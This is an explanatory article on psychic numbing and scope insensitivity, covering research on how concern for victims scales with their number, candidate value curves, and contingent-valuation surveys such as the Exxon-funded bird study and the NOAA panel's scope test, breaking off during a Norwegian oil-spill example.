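# Psychic numbing, scope insensitivity and how people feel about human extinction

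## What psychic numbing and scope insensitivity mean

Psychic numbing and scope insensitivity mean that people's concern for victims does not keep pace with the number of victims. When 18-month-old Jessica McClure fell 22 feet into an abandoned well shaft, the world followed the rescue for two and a half days, and almost twenty years later a website still showed photographs of it. In Darfur, a region of Sudan, militias were killing people on a large scale, and estimates in 2005 ranged from 60,000 to 400,000 dead. In all of 2004, the American network ABC gave Darfur 18 minutes of its nightly news, NBC gave it five and CBS three. The psychologist Paul Slovic used both cases in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), the starting point of the modern research on the subject.

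This contrast proves little by itself, because the two cases differ in more than the number of victims. A child in a well is easy to film during the days a rescue takes, while Darfur was remote and politically complicated. To learn whether the number of victims matters, a researcher has to change only that number and keep everything else the same.

### Slower growth, no growth, and a fall

Suppose people give an average of ten dollars to treat one sick child. For eight such children they might give eighty dollars, in which case their concern would have grown in proportion to the need. They might instead give twenty-eight dollars, which is more than they gave for one child but only $3.50 per child. They might also give ten dollars again, or only six, which is less than they gave for one child alone.

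Twenty-eight, ten and six dollars are different findings. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on the feelings that discourage helping, describes the difference as a sum. Under numbing, one life plus one life may count for less than two lives, while under a true fading of compassion they may count for less than one. A flat response falls in between, with two lives counting the same as one.

Writers on the subject often don't distinguish concern that grows more slowly from concern that falls. *The Risks We Dread*, a paper on fear of disasters, describes earlier studies as showing that willingness to give decreases as more people suffer, and attributes the decrease to diminishing sensitivity. *Psychic Numbing*, a web page for general readers from The Arithmetic of Compassion, compares diminishing sensitivity to failing to notice the difference between 30 lit candles and 31. But if each further victim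 adds a little less concern than the one before, total concern still rises, so an actual fall needs some other cause. Slovic wrote in 2007 that diminishing sensitivity implies a strong response to the first deaths that then holds up as losses mount, so it cannot fully explain indifference to genocide. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (2013), by Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, repeats the point.

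Researchers can identify a fall by comparing two group sizes, provided the *total* response to the larger group is lower. A lower response per victim doesn't distinguish the three patterns, because all of them produce it. Researchers need at least three sizes to identify slowing growth, because they have to see the increases shrink, and the choice of sizes affects what they find. *The Risks We Dread* predicts that fear of a threat to one's own community grows between 10 deaths and 100 and then stays about the same at 1,000. If so, testing only 100 and 1,000 deaths would show a flat response, while testing only 10 and 100 would show growth.

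Flatness is the hardest of the three to establish, since a weak study also tends to find no difference. *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, a 2025 study, found no significant difference in distress between people looking at a group and at one person, and its authors suggested psychophysical numbing as a possible reason. They also reported that distress was near the bottom of the scale throughout, probably because the faces were neutral and came with no story of need, so the study could hardly have detected any of the patterns. A convincing flat result needs a measure that can register a change and enough participants to rule out an important rise.

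Economists summarise this with one number, the scope elasticity, which is the percentage change in what people will pay for a good when its size increases by one per cent. If the elasticity is one, the amount people will pay rises in proportion to the size of the good. Between zero and one, it rises more slowly than the size. At zero it stays the same, and below zero it falls as the good gets larger.

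### The names of the effects

*Psychic numbing* is the broadest term and means the loss of feeling in the face of mass death. *Psychophysical numbing* is narrower and means that each further life at risk adds less concern than the one before. *Scope insensitivity* means that a response, whether a feeling, a payment or a judgment, changes little or not at all when the size of the problem changes greatly. *Frozen by stress* describes an example from the psychologists Hsee and Rottenstreich, in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotional way said they would give about as much to save one panda as to save four.

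*Compassion fade* is an actual fall in compassion as the number of victims grows, and its extreme form is the *collapse of compassion*. *Compassion Fade*, a 2014 paper, uses the term for both feeling and behaviour. These can change separately, since a person may feel less but give the same amount out of duty. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, for instance, treats "psychic numbing" and "compassion fade" as two labels for the tendency to help a single person more readily than many.

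That tendency has two versions. The *identifiable victim effect* is greater help for a particular, identified victim than for unidentified or statistical ones. For example, people may give more to a named seven-year-old with a photograph than in response to a line about three million hungry children. This comparison changes both the number of victims and how vividly they are presented. The *singularity effect* is greater help for one victim than for a group with the same need. The cleanest tests of it also name and picture the members of the group, because otherwise the difference in help could be due to vividness rather than number.

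*Proportion dominance* means that people give more weight to the share of a group that is saved than to the number saved. For example, Slovic expected that a plan to save 80% of 100 lives would get more support than a plan to save 20% of 1,000 when people judged each on its own, although the second plan saves 200 people and the first 80. *Pseudo-inefficacy* means that people feel less good about helping, or help less, because there are others they cannot help.

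### From the bomb to the genocide statistic

Philosophers had the idea before psychologists measured it. Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in his 1956 book *The Obsolescence of the Human* that people's power to make things had outgrown their other faculties. He called this the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists the forms this gap takes in Anders's book, including gaps between making and imagining and between doing and feeling.

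A year later, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders put rough numbers on it. He wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten, but has no difficulty destroying a hundred thousand. Taken as a claim about concern, this means that feeling reaches a ceiling and then stays flat. Read the same way, his maxim "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance" goes further and claims that feeling falls as the deeds grow. Anders measured neither effect, and he was writing about the people who build and use such weapons rather than people who read about the dead.

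The term "psychic numbing" comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who spent six months in Hiroshima in 1962. Lifton (1970) recalled interviewing 75 survivors of the atomic bomb intensively. He drew about half of them at random from an official list and chose the others because they had been active in atomic bomb problems. In *Partisan Review* (1970), he explained the survivors' "psychic closing-off" as a form of protection. Their unspoken reasoning was that if they felt nothing, then death was not taking place. The shutdown was temporary, and it spared them a worse and more lasting collapse.

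Lifton later applied the idea to people who had never been near a bomb. In a 2022 conversation about the war in Ukraine, Carroll and Lifton discussed why the public so often slips from reasonable fear of nuclear war into complacency. Lifton attributed this to numbing, "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". However, his interviews with survivors don't show how feeling changes with the number of victims, because everyone he interviewed had lived through the same enormous event.

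Slovic used Lifton's term to explain why decent people, who will go to great lengths for one person in trouble, have repeatedly ignored genocide. His explanation centred on the number of victims. He noted that numbing had allowed rescue workers in Hiroshima to function, but that it helps no one when it happens to people reading a newspaper.

Slovic's explanation is based on *affect*, the feeling that something is good or bad, whether or not one is aware of it. Attention and mental images produce feeling, and feeling moves people to help. A single child holds attention and is easy to picture, but a death toll gives people nothing to picture, so the number alone does not move them to help. Slovic concluded that laws and institutions would have to prompt action where feeling could not. He presented this mechanism as one that may operate in many cases of neglect, alongside political and military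 obstacles, and said that it needed further testing. That testing has continued and now includes brain studies, such as *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026).

### How the experiments work

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees one version of a case, and the researcher compares the groups. Slovic and three co-workers used this design to test support for an airport safety measure. Students who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives supported it more strongly than students who read that it would save 150 lives, even though 98% of 150 is only 147. No student saw both descriptions, so none chose 147 lives over 150. In a *within-subjects* design, the same people respond to several versions. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but participants can often guess what the experimenter is varying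 and make their answers more consistent.

Researchers also distinguish *separate evaluation*, judging one case alone, from *joint evaluation*, judging several side by side. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people in Israel to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total sum needed in both cases. Judged separately, single children drew far larger contributions than the group. But when Kogut and Ritov had people choose between one of the children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Appeals usually reach people one at a time, as in separate evaluation, but joint evaluation better reveals whether people think the number matters.

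It also matters whether the money is real. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person says they would pay, or does pay, for an outcome, and those amounts can be very different. The panda donors only stated a figure, as do people in *contingent valuation* surveys, which ask what they would pay for a public good with no market price. But in some charity experiments, participants can donate part of what they have just earned. Real gifts are better evidence of motivation, though the sums are small. In one experiment that Slovic describes, the maximum was five dollars.

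Two more terms help in judging how solid a result is. In a *preregistered replication*, researchers repeat an earlier experiment after recording their hypothesis, sample and analysis, so that they cannot later pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. Replication matters here because the advantage of the single victim does not always appear; *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find it. An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, which statistical significance does not. One common measure, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual responses. If donations have a standard deviation of two dollars and one group gives 40 cents more than the other, *d* is 0.2. With thousands of participants, a difference that small can be highly significant even though the two groups' donations overlap almost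 entirely.

### Extinction, and two kinds of weight

Human extinction means that no human beings are alive and none will ever be born. A catastrophe that caused it today would kill about eight billion people and prevent every later generation from existing. Either loss could happen without the other, since humanity could die out without a single early death if everyone stopped having children, and a disaster could kill nearly everyone but leave enough survivors to start again. Anders considered both losses, writing that the killing of present mankind would also take away the mankind to come. He included the past as well, since nobody would be left to remember it.

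Research on psychic numbing applies most directly to the deaths that extinction would cause. It is harder to apply to future generations, because they have no faces or names and no one can say how many there would be. Philosophers dispute whether it is a loss to anyone if those generations never exist, so a person unmoved by the prospect may be numb or may not believe it is a loss.

This is one reason to separate *felt weight*, how strongly an outcome moves a person emotionally, from *judged weight*, how important the person concludes it is. Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but talked impersonally about a hundred million dead in a nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." His feelings had stopped responding to the number of deaths, but he plainly did not think the hundred million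 mattered less. Ratings of distress or sympathy measure felt weight, while asking people which of two disasters is worse comes closer to measuring judged weight. Donations reflect both, and they also depend on what donors can afford and whether they expect the money to help. Equal donations for one child and for eight therefore do not show that people think the eight matter no more than the one.

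## How concern might depend on the number of victims

If every life counts the same, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. This gives a straight line on a graph, V = N, where V is the value a person puts on the rescue, measured in units of one life. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) write it as R = X × N, the aid for one victim multiplied by the number of victims. They assume that each life costs the same to save, but often it doesn't. A village may need one well whether ten people drink from it or two hundred, and a donor who gives the same amount in both cases isn't undervaluing anyone.

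Slovic also drew a steeper curve for how people ought to value lives, arguing that a very large loss threatens the survival of a community as well as its members. Dickert and colleagues express this as a formula in which the value of N lives is N up to some threshold T and N^b above it, with b greater than one. Taken literally, the formula jumps at the threshold. If T is 100,000 and b is 1.2, one more person in danger would raise the value from 100,000 to about a million. Writing the upper part as T × (N/T)^b removes the jump while still making value grow faster than N above the threshold. A reviewer suggested to Dickert and colleagues that if a group needs a certain number of survivors to continue, value might climb steeply up to that number and then level off or drop.

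### Curves that flatten and curves that fall

The curves for how people actually respond come from research on the senses. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it grows by a fixed percentage, so a strong stimulus needs a larger addition than a weak one. Gustav Fechner modelled this with a logarithm. S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted better, usually with an exponent below one. Some studies of brightness have found an exponent of 0.5, which means that a light four times as intense looks twice as bright.

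Slovic proposed that the value people place on lives may follow a power function, V = N^a, where V is the value, N is the number of lives and a is between zero and one. At a = 0.5, eight sick children count for about 2.8 times as much as one, so a donor who gives $10 to help one child would give about $28 to help eight.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of victims adds the same amount of concern. The version V = log2(1 + N) is convenient because it gives zero for no lives and one for a single life. Slovic and colleagues point to evidence that people also represent numbers logarithmically. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene described an experiment in which people took longer to say that 9 is larger than 8 than to say that 2 is larger than 1. He concluded that the brain spaces quantities much like a slide rule, with equal distances between 1 and 2, 2 and 4, and 4 and 8.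 If so, people may lose some sensitivity when they take in the number, before they feel anything about the victims.

Experiments with small groups of victims cannot show whether concern grows with the square root or the logarithm of the number of lives at stake. For eight lives the two formulas give 2.8 and 3.2, a difference too small for any donation study to detect. For a million lives they give 1,000 and 20. A power curve has the same scope elasticity at every size, equal to its exponent, while the elasticity of this logarithm falls from about 0.21 at a hundred lives to 0.07 at a million.

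*The size and distribution of donations* (Soyer and Hogarth, 2011) cites one measured exponent, from an experimental game run by the economist James Andreoni. The average participant treated a gift of x to one person as equivalent to gifts of x/n^0.68 to each of n people. Giving the same sum to each of ten people was therefore equivalent to giving one person about 4.8 times that sum. The game involved small amounts of money, so the figure is at best weak evidence about how people value lives.

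If concern follows a logarithm or a power curve with a positive exponent, it keeps rising as the number of victims grows. To explain indifference to genocide, Slovic needed a curve that falls, and he suggested one on which feeling is strongest for a single victim, starts to decline at two, and collapses at some larger number that is only "a statistic". Dickert and colleagues write this as V = N^−b, with b between zero and one. This formula fits his description imperfectly, because its steepest drop comes at the start. With b at 0.5, concern drops by 29% when a second victim appears and then declines more and more slowly. Slovic based the curve on experiments with one, two and eight victims, so its shape for thousands of victims is extrapolation. He also meant it to describe feeling, so it applies to help only to the extent that feeling drives help.

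In an inverted U, by contrast, concern rises over the first several victims before it falls. Dickert and colleagues mention this shape when discussing emotional involvement, because too little or too much of it can keep people from reacting. If involvement grows with the number of victims, concern would peak at some intermediate number. For example, V = N/(1 + (N/100)²) peaks at 100 victims, an arbitrary choice. If concern followed this curve, an experiment comparing one victim with eight would find a clear rise and miss the later fall.

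### The curves worked through

The tables below use an exponent of 0.5 for the power curve and −0.5 for the collapse. The curve for threatened groups has its threshold at 100,000 and an exponent of 1.2 above it. For comparison, the tables also include the flat curve, on which any number of victims counts as one.

Total value of saving N lives:

| Curve | 1 life | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
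| Equal value | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Threatened group | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,580,000 |
| Power | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapse | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Inverted U | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.01 |

Value added by one further life:

| Curve | After 1 life | After 100 | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
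| Threatened group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Power | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Logarithm | 0.58 | 0.014 | 0.00014 | 0.0000014 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse | −0.29 | −0.0005 | −0.0000005 | almost 0 |
| Inverted U | 1 | −0.002 | −0.0001 | almost 0 |

Once a million lives are at stake, it takes about 2,000 more to add as much value on the power curve as the first life did, and another million on the logarithm. But at that size, one more life changes the value very little on any of the curves in the bottom five rows of the second table, so someone who is indifferent to the millionth death could be on any of them. The five curves differ in the total value they give a million lives, which ranges from 1,000 down to a thousandth.

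### Why feeling might not keep up

Slovic connected the flattening curve to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further step away from that point matters less, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. Suppose a rescue saves 5,000 people, and felt loss grows with the square root of the number of deaths. If 10,000 people were in danger, the rescue cuts the felt loss from 100 to 71. If a million were in danger, it cuts the loss from 1,000 to 997.5. The same rescue matters less in the larger disaster, even though concern about that disaster as a whole is ten times greater. If diminishing sensitivity is the cause, concern should flatten even when the victims have no names or faces.

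Feelings themselves may show the same diminishing sensitivity. *Models of Affective Decision Making* reports that people's feelings about sums of money did, and that a model based on those feelings predicted choices better than existing value-based models.

The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging something by how one feels about it. The standard evidence concerns technology. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and the reverse. This would be expected if a single overall feeling drove both judgments. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication in two large studies, again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit across three technologies.

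*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged public problems such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon. Some said how much they would pay, while others rated their political support, the importance of the problem or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Across 37 problems, the four measures gave much the same ranking, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Kahneman and colleagues took this as a sign that one feeling lies behind all four answers. However, the correlations are between group averages, and individuals may be much less consistent.

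The affect heuristic alone doesn't predict a particular curve relating concern to the number of victims. It does imply that a change in feeling should change how much people give even when the number of victims stays the same, and that groups should receive less help only where people feel less for them. Another explanation is needed for why feeling doesn't grow with the number of victims.

One explanation draws on research by the psychologists David Hamilton and Steven Sherman, among others, which found that people see an individual as a coherent unit, think about that individual more extensively than about a group and form a clearer impression. If this explains the loss of concern for groups, a group that looks like a unit should attract more concern than one that doesn't. Rimtailing's *Collapse to Soles When Asking for Money* (2012), a post on a retail blog, describes a test of this idea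 by researchers from Michigan and London. Appeals on the lending site Kiva attracted loans faster when the people in the photograph looked tightly organised, and poor children received larger donations when donors read that they belonged to one family. For child prisoners the effect reversed, and a cohesive group received less than isolated individuals did. This reversal fits the idea that unity sharpens both good and bad impressions, but an account based only on sympathy for single victims would not predict it.

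Attention and mental images offer another explanation. The writer Annie Dillard once told her seven-year-old daughter that it was hard to imagine 138,000 people drowning, the toll of a 1991 disaster in Bangladesh. "No, it's easy," the girl said, and described lots and lots of dots in blue water. She had an image, but it had no people in it. If feeling depends on attention to someone in particular, it should weaken as attention spreads across a group, and a display that leads people to look at each victim in turn should restore it. Making the victims a family would help less, unless it also made them easier to picture. (A rival explanation is that people can feel for the many but hold the feeling down.)

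Kahneman and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism, valuation by prototype, in which people asked about a large set picture one representative member, respond to that, and neglect the size of the set. They would then picture the same bird and offer to pay the same amount whether asked about two thousand birds or two hundred thousand. This predicts that concern stays flat as the number of victims grows, and it gives no reason for concern to fall as long as the added victims resemble the first. It also implies that making the typical victim more appealing should change the response more than multiplying the number of victims by a hundred.

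### Valuing by feeling and by calculation

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich argued in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) that people can judge value by feeling or by calculation. People who rely on feeling notice whether there is anything to care about but are largely insensitive to how much of it there is. The value they assign jumps when the number goes from zero to one and changes little after that. When people calculate, value rises with the number in something closer to a straight line. Real judgments mix the two methods, and Hsee and Rottenstreich suggested that this may be why so many value curves bend.

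In their panda experiment, University of Chicago undergraduates stated the most they would donate to rescue endangered pandas found in a remote part of Asia. There were either one or four pandas, each shown as a cute picture or as a dot. With pictures, Rimtailing reports, the average was $19.49 for one panda and $18.95 for four. With dots, the average was $11.67 for one panda, and Soyer and Hogarth note that it was higher for four.

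The 54-cent drop in the picture condition was not statistically significant, so it is no evidence of compassion fade. Offers in that condition were roughly flat regardless of the number of pandas. Pictures also raised the amount offered for a single panda by almost eight dollars, so feeling increased concern while removing sensitivity to number. In another of their experiments, people said what they would pay for five or ten Madonna CDs. The number mattered less to those who had first described their feelings about emotional topics than to those who had first solved arithmetic problems.

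Later work makes the theory look weaker. Gong and Baron (2011) tested it in three studies in *The generality of the emotion effect on magnitude sensitivity*. The first, on willingness to pay, found that emotion went with more sensitivity to magnitude, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Feldman and Tam (2021) repeated an experiment from the original paper that compared music books with cash. According to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in an atlas of replications, people were again less sensitive to the monetary value of the music books than to that of the cash, but the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 2% in the original. The atlas lists the result as mixed. An effect that small could not by itself explain why people neglect mass suffering.

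Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) raise a deeper objection, about the shape of the curve, in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*. They point out that these experiments typically compare two quantities, with zero assumed to be worth nothing, which is too little to trace a curve. They argue that quick, intuitive thinking ranks the available options, while slower calculation measures the distances between them. If people saw appeals for 100, 900 and 1,000 victims and only ranked them, 900 would fall halfway between the other two. The last 100 victims would then add as much concern as the 800 before them, and the curve would get steeper. With appeals for 100, 200 and 1,000, it would flatten instead. In their experiments, which covered charities as well as pizzas and apartments, the curves bent more under time pressure and less among people who did better on a test of reflective thinking.

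If Schley and colleagues are right, researchers should be able to reverse the bend in the curve by changing which numbers people see together. No other account here predicts that. Their account applies less to the students in the panda study, who each saw only one number and had nothing to rank it against.

### Which curve people endorse

Dickert and colleagues asked 41 participants at the University of Vienna how up to 5,000 euros should be distributed in an African village of 100 people with a severe food shortage. Participants saw three graphs, in which the money rose at a constant rate, rose at a slowing rate, or fell as the number of hungry villagers grew. They agreed most with the constant rate, and significantly more of them chose it than the slowing rate. Nobody chose the falling curve. When asked how aid organisations really allocate money, most picked the slowing curve, though that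 result fell short of conventional statistical significance.

The same people then chose between two food projects, one saving 102 of 115 people at risk and the other 105 of 247. Most chose to save the 102. Dickert and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the curve people endorse and the one they apply, and suggest that the high proportion saved was probably what attracted them. People's choices did depart from the curve they endorsed, but a flattening curve for lives saved cannot explain this, because on any rising curve 105 lives are worth more than 102. Diminishing sensitivity favours the smaller rescue only if people start from the number in danger, as in prospect theory. On a square-root curve, cutting the deaths from 115 to 13 then reduces felt loss by 7.1 units, and cutting them from 247 to 142 reduces it by 3.8. Choosing the smaller rescue also meant giving up only three hypothetical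 lives. A choice between saving 102 and saving 200 would have better tested whether people meant what they said about the straight line.

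## Surveys of willingness to pay

The largest body of evidence on how willingness to pay depends on the size of a problem comes from economists trying to price environmental damage. If an oil spill kills fish, a court can use the market price of the catch to work out what the fishermen lost. But some people who will never visit the coast are still glad that it exists. Economists call this passive-use value, and no market records its loss. Contingent valuation estimates that loss with a survey, which describes a programme that would prevent a future spill and asks either for the most a person would pay or for a yes or no vote on the programme at a stated cost in tax.

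Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, note that average answers are often between $20 and $50, which comes to billions of dollars across 100 million American households. They argued that because there is no market to check such a figure against, the answers should at least be consistent with one another. In a scope test, which checks one kind of consistency, researchers describe a small version of a programme to one random group and a large version to another, and see whether the second group offers more. If people would pay the same to prevent a small spill and a huge one, their answers can't help a court decide what either spill cost.

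### Ontario's lakes and Exxon's experiments

Daniel Kahneman raised the problem in 1984, at a workshop of the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) describes his evidence, a telephone survey about taxes to maintain the quality of fishing in Ontario. The survey covered two regions, Muskoka and Haliburton, and Ontario as a whole. Kahneman's graph had a curve for each of the three, and the curves looked much alike. He concluded that people would pay almost as much for any one region as for all of Ontario.

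The economist Richard Carson later measured the graph and reported in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) that people offered about 50% more for all the lakes than for Muskoka's alone, and that Kahneman never published a statistical test of the difference. Carson thought 50% was clearly more than a slight increase. Whether the increase is large depends on how many more lakes the province has than Muskoka. If it had a hundred times as many, a square-root curve would multiply the payment by ten. A payment only 1.5 times as large would imply a power curve with an exponent of 0.09, which is nearly flat.

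The question became urgent in March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. That same year, a federal appeals court upheld claims for passive-use losses, provided they could be measured reliably. Exxon paid for a series of studies of whether contingent valuation could do this. The company had a financial interest in the answer, since it might owe money for the feelings of households across the country if the method proved reliable. Carson wasn't neutral either, having co-written a standard handbook on the method. But he worked from the Exxon researchers' data, so readers can judge his objections on their merits.

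In one of the Exxon studies, Peter Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep logging out of one of three western wilderness areas, of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They found no significant difference and concluded that such surveys do not measure economic preferences. However, they tested for any difference among the three areas, without taking the order of their sizes into account. When Carson and a colleague fitted a line to the same answers, willingness to pay increased significantly with acreage.

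The three areas were a poor choice for a scope test, because the largest was less than twice the size of the smallest. If payment rose with area on a power curve with an exponent of 0.4, people would offer only 28% more for the largest, a difference that is easy to miss. The same study also compared the largest area with all 57 wilderness areas, which together had about ten times as much land. People offered an average of $28.54 to protect the largest area alone and $78.90, nearly three times as much, to protect all 57. Carson calculated that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

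### The bird study

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues reported another of the Exxon results, which Arrow and colleagues called "very striking", in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992, reissued 2010). They asked people in Atlanta shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The respondents, many of them young, filled in the questionnaire themselves. Each questionnaire gave the number of birds as about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, and also as a share of the population. David Schkade and John Payne later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people at a market research firm, who thought aloud while they answered.

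| Birds saved | Share of the population, as worded | Mall mean | Mall median | Think-aloud mean | Think-aloud median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | $80 | $25 | $84 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | $78 | $25 | $62 | $30 |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | $88 | $25 | $122 | $50 |

In the malls, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by 10%, which was not statistically significant, and left the median unchanged. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the method was neither valid nor reliable enough for assessing damages.

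The wording of the shares complicates this conclusion because it hides how much they differ. If 200,000 birds are about 2% of the population, 2,000 are about 0.02%, so the share saved also grows a hundredfold. Someone who cares mainly about the proportion saved would have read three descriptions of a very small proportion, and Arrow and colleagues accepted that respondents may have treated the programmes as much the same. They still found the answers hard to explain. Each further bird might well be worth less than the one before, but people who offer $80 for the first 2,000 should offer something for the next 198,000.

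A few very large answers had distorted the averages, so Carson reanalysed the data using averages that left out the extremes. He found that payment rose significantly with the share of birds saved, by about $8.50 for each percentage point. At that rate, payment rises by a third, from about $48 to about $64, when the number of birds rises a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000. The trimmed averages still did not rise at every step. Carson conceded that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick survey in a shopping mall should probably count the study in favour of insensitivity.

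Carson's case is stronger for the think-aloud version. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference between their three groups, but they too had used a test that ignored the order of the programme sizes. Carson fitted a line to the logarithms of the payments, which reduces the influence of huge answers, and found that payments rose significantly, roughly doubling between the smallest programme and the largest. With the two largest answers removed, the averages were $54, $62 and $88. He chose these methods after the data were in, which makes a favourable result easier to find. But groups of about 30 people were too small to establish that the response was flat. In the 2,000-bird group, the average was $84 with a standard error (a measure of how far an average may be off by chance) of $35.

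### Paying for moral satisfaction

Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people who answer these surveys are buying "moral satisfaction", the pleasure of contributing to a good cause, which other writers call a warm glow. Someone who gets as much of this satisfaction from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000 will offer the same amount for either.

Kahneman and Knetsch used a short telephone survey that asked three groups how much they would pay for public services, starting each group with a different service. The first group offered an average of $136 for improved environmental services. The second offered $152 for better preparation for disasters, which Kahneman and Knetsch considered a part of environmental services. The third offered $123 for rescue equipment and trained staff, a part of disaster preparation. People thus offered almost as much for the smallest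 service as for the largest. But those who had just been asked about disaster preparation offered only $75 for the rescue equipment and staff, and those who had been asked about both larger services offered $14.

Carson objected that the first group had no reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparation, so these respondents weren't valuing a larger version of the same thing. He also pointed out that economic theory predicts a lower value for whatever comes later in a list, because people who have just promised money have less left to spend and may need the next item less. The medians, $50 for each of the two larger services and $25 for the rescue equipment, fit his view somewhat better than the averages do.

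Many economists also thought the motive didn't matter. If a person would really give up $25 to save some birds, they argued, saving the birds is worth $25 to that person, whether the person loves birds or wants to feel generous. One of them, Harrison, wrote that he called his own utility "jolly" and that Kahneman and Knetsch could call theirs whatever they liked. Arrow and colleagues were more concerned about the motive, because the pleasure of giving might be real but not something a polluter should pay for.

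The economists' reply shows at most that paying for moral satisfaction is a real preference. It doesn't explain why people would pay the same amount regardless of the number of birds. Kahneman and Knetsch's theory doesn't fully explain this either, since they allowed that some causes may give more satisfaction than others. If larger rescues give more satisfaction, the theory is compatible with payments that rise with the number of birds as well as payments that stay the same. To test the theory, a researcher would have to separate the people who pay for moral satisfaction from the rest.

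### The panel's rule

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the US rules for oil-spill damages, appointed a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In its 1993 report, the panel accepted contingent valuation as a starting point for courts, under strict conditions. It preferred face-to-face interviews and a yes or no vote at a stated price, because people can use an open question to make a point by naming a large sum. It also said it would judge a survey's findings "unreliable" if they showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult".

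The panel rejected the easiest way to pass a scope test, asking each person about programmes of several sizes, because it feared that people would give larger figures for larger programmes without valuing them realistically. Carson replied with a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but put a much lower value on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's mineral towers. They were evidently considering what each rise would do to the lake, not just adding money for each step.

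Many researchers took "inadequate" to mean "not statistically significant". In 1994 members of the panel explained that they had not meant this. They wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate", and that whether a response is plausible is "a judgment call" that depends on the case. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) quotes their explanation at length. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for plausibility because it also depends on the number of respondents.

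This distinction limits what Carson's 1997 review can show. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for different versions of a good, 19 of them concerning goods with substantial passive-use value. Heberlein and colleagues counted only 22 studies of scope in the same review, of which four found no effect and two had mixed results. Both counts show that respondents are sometimes sensitive to size, but neither shows how steeply their payments rise with it.

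Few of the studies concerned human victims. In one, the amount people would pay to prevent deaths in car accidents changed with the number of deaths, but in some early surveys on food safety, willingness to pay did not change with the size of the risk. Most of the others dealt with water, forests and wildlife, where people may have good reasons not to want more. Heberlein and colleagues, for example, asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about populations of 300 and 800 wolves, and some people would welcome 300 but be alarmed by 800. It is hard to think of a similar reason for wanting fewer people rescued, so results for wildlife may not carry over to human lives.

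People sometimes offer less money when more would be protected. In a Kentucky survey, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them. The economist who ran the survey thought they hadn't believed that anyone could preserve every farm, and Carson agreed. If they were right, an analyst who looked only at the payments would have mistaken disbelief for fading concern.

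### Working out a scope elasticity

Many economists now use the scope elasticity to measure the size of a response and judge whether it is plausible. It can be calculated, for example, from a Norwegian survey reported in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020), which asked 1,400 people about a future oil spill in the Lofoten islands, in Arctic Norway. Each person read about a spill of one of four sizes, from a small one that would soil 5 kilometres of coast to a very large one that would soil 400, and voted for or against an annual tax to prevent it. The estimated payment per household was 1,086 Norwegian kroner (NOK) for the small spill, 1,418 for the medium, 1,639 for the large and 1,869 for the very large.

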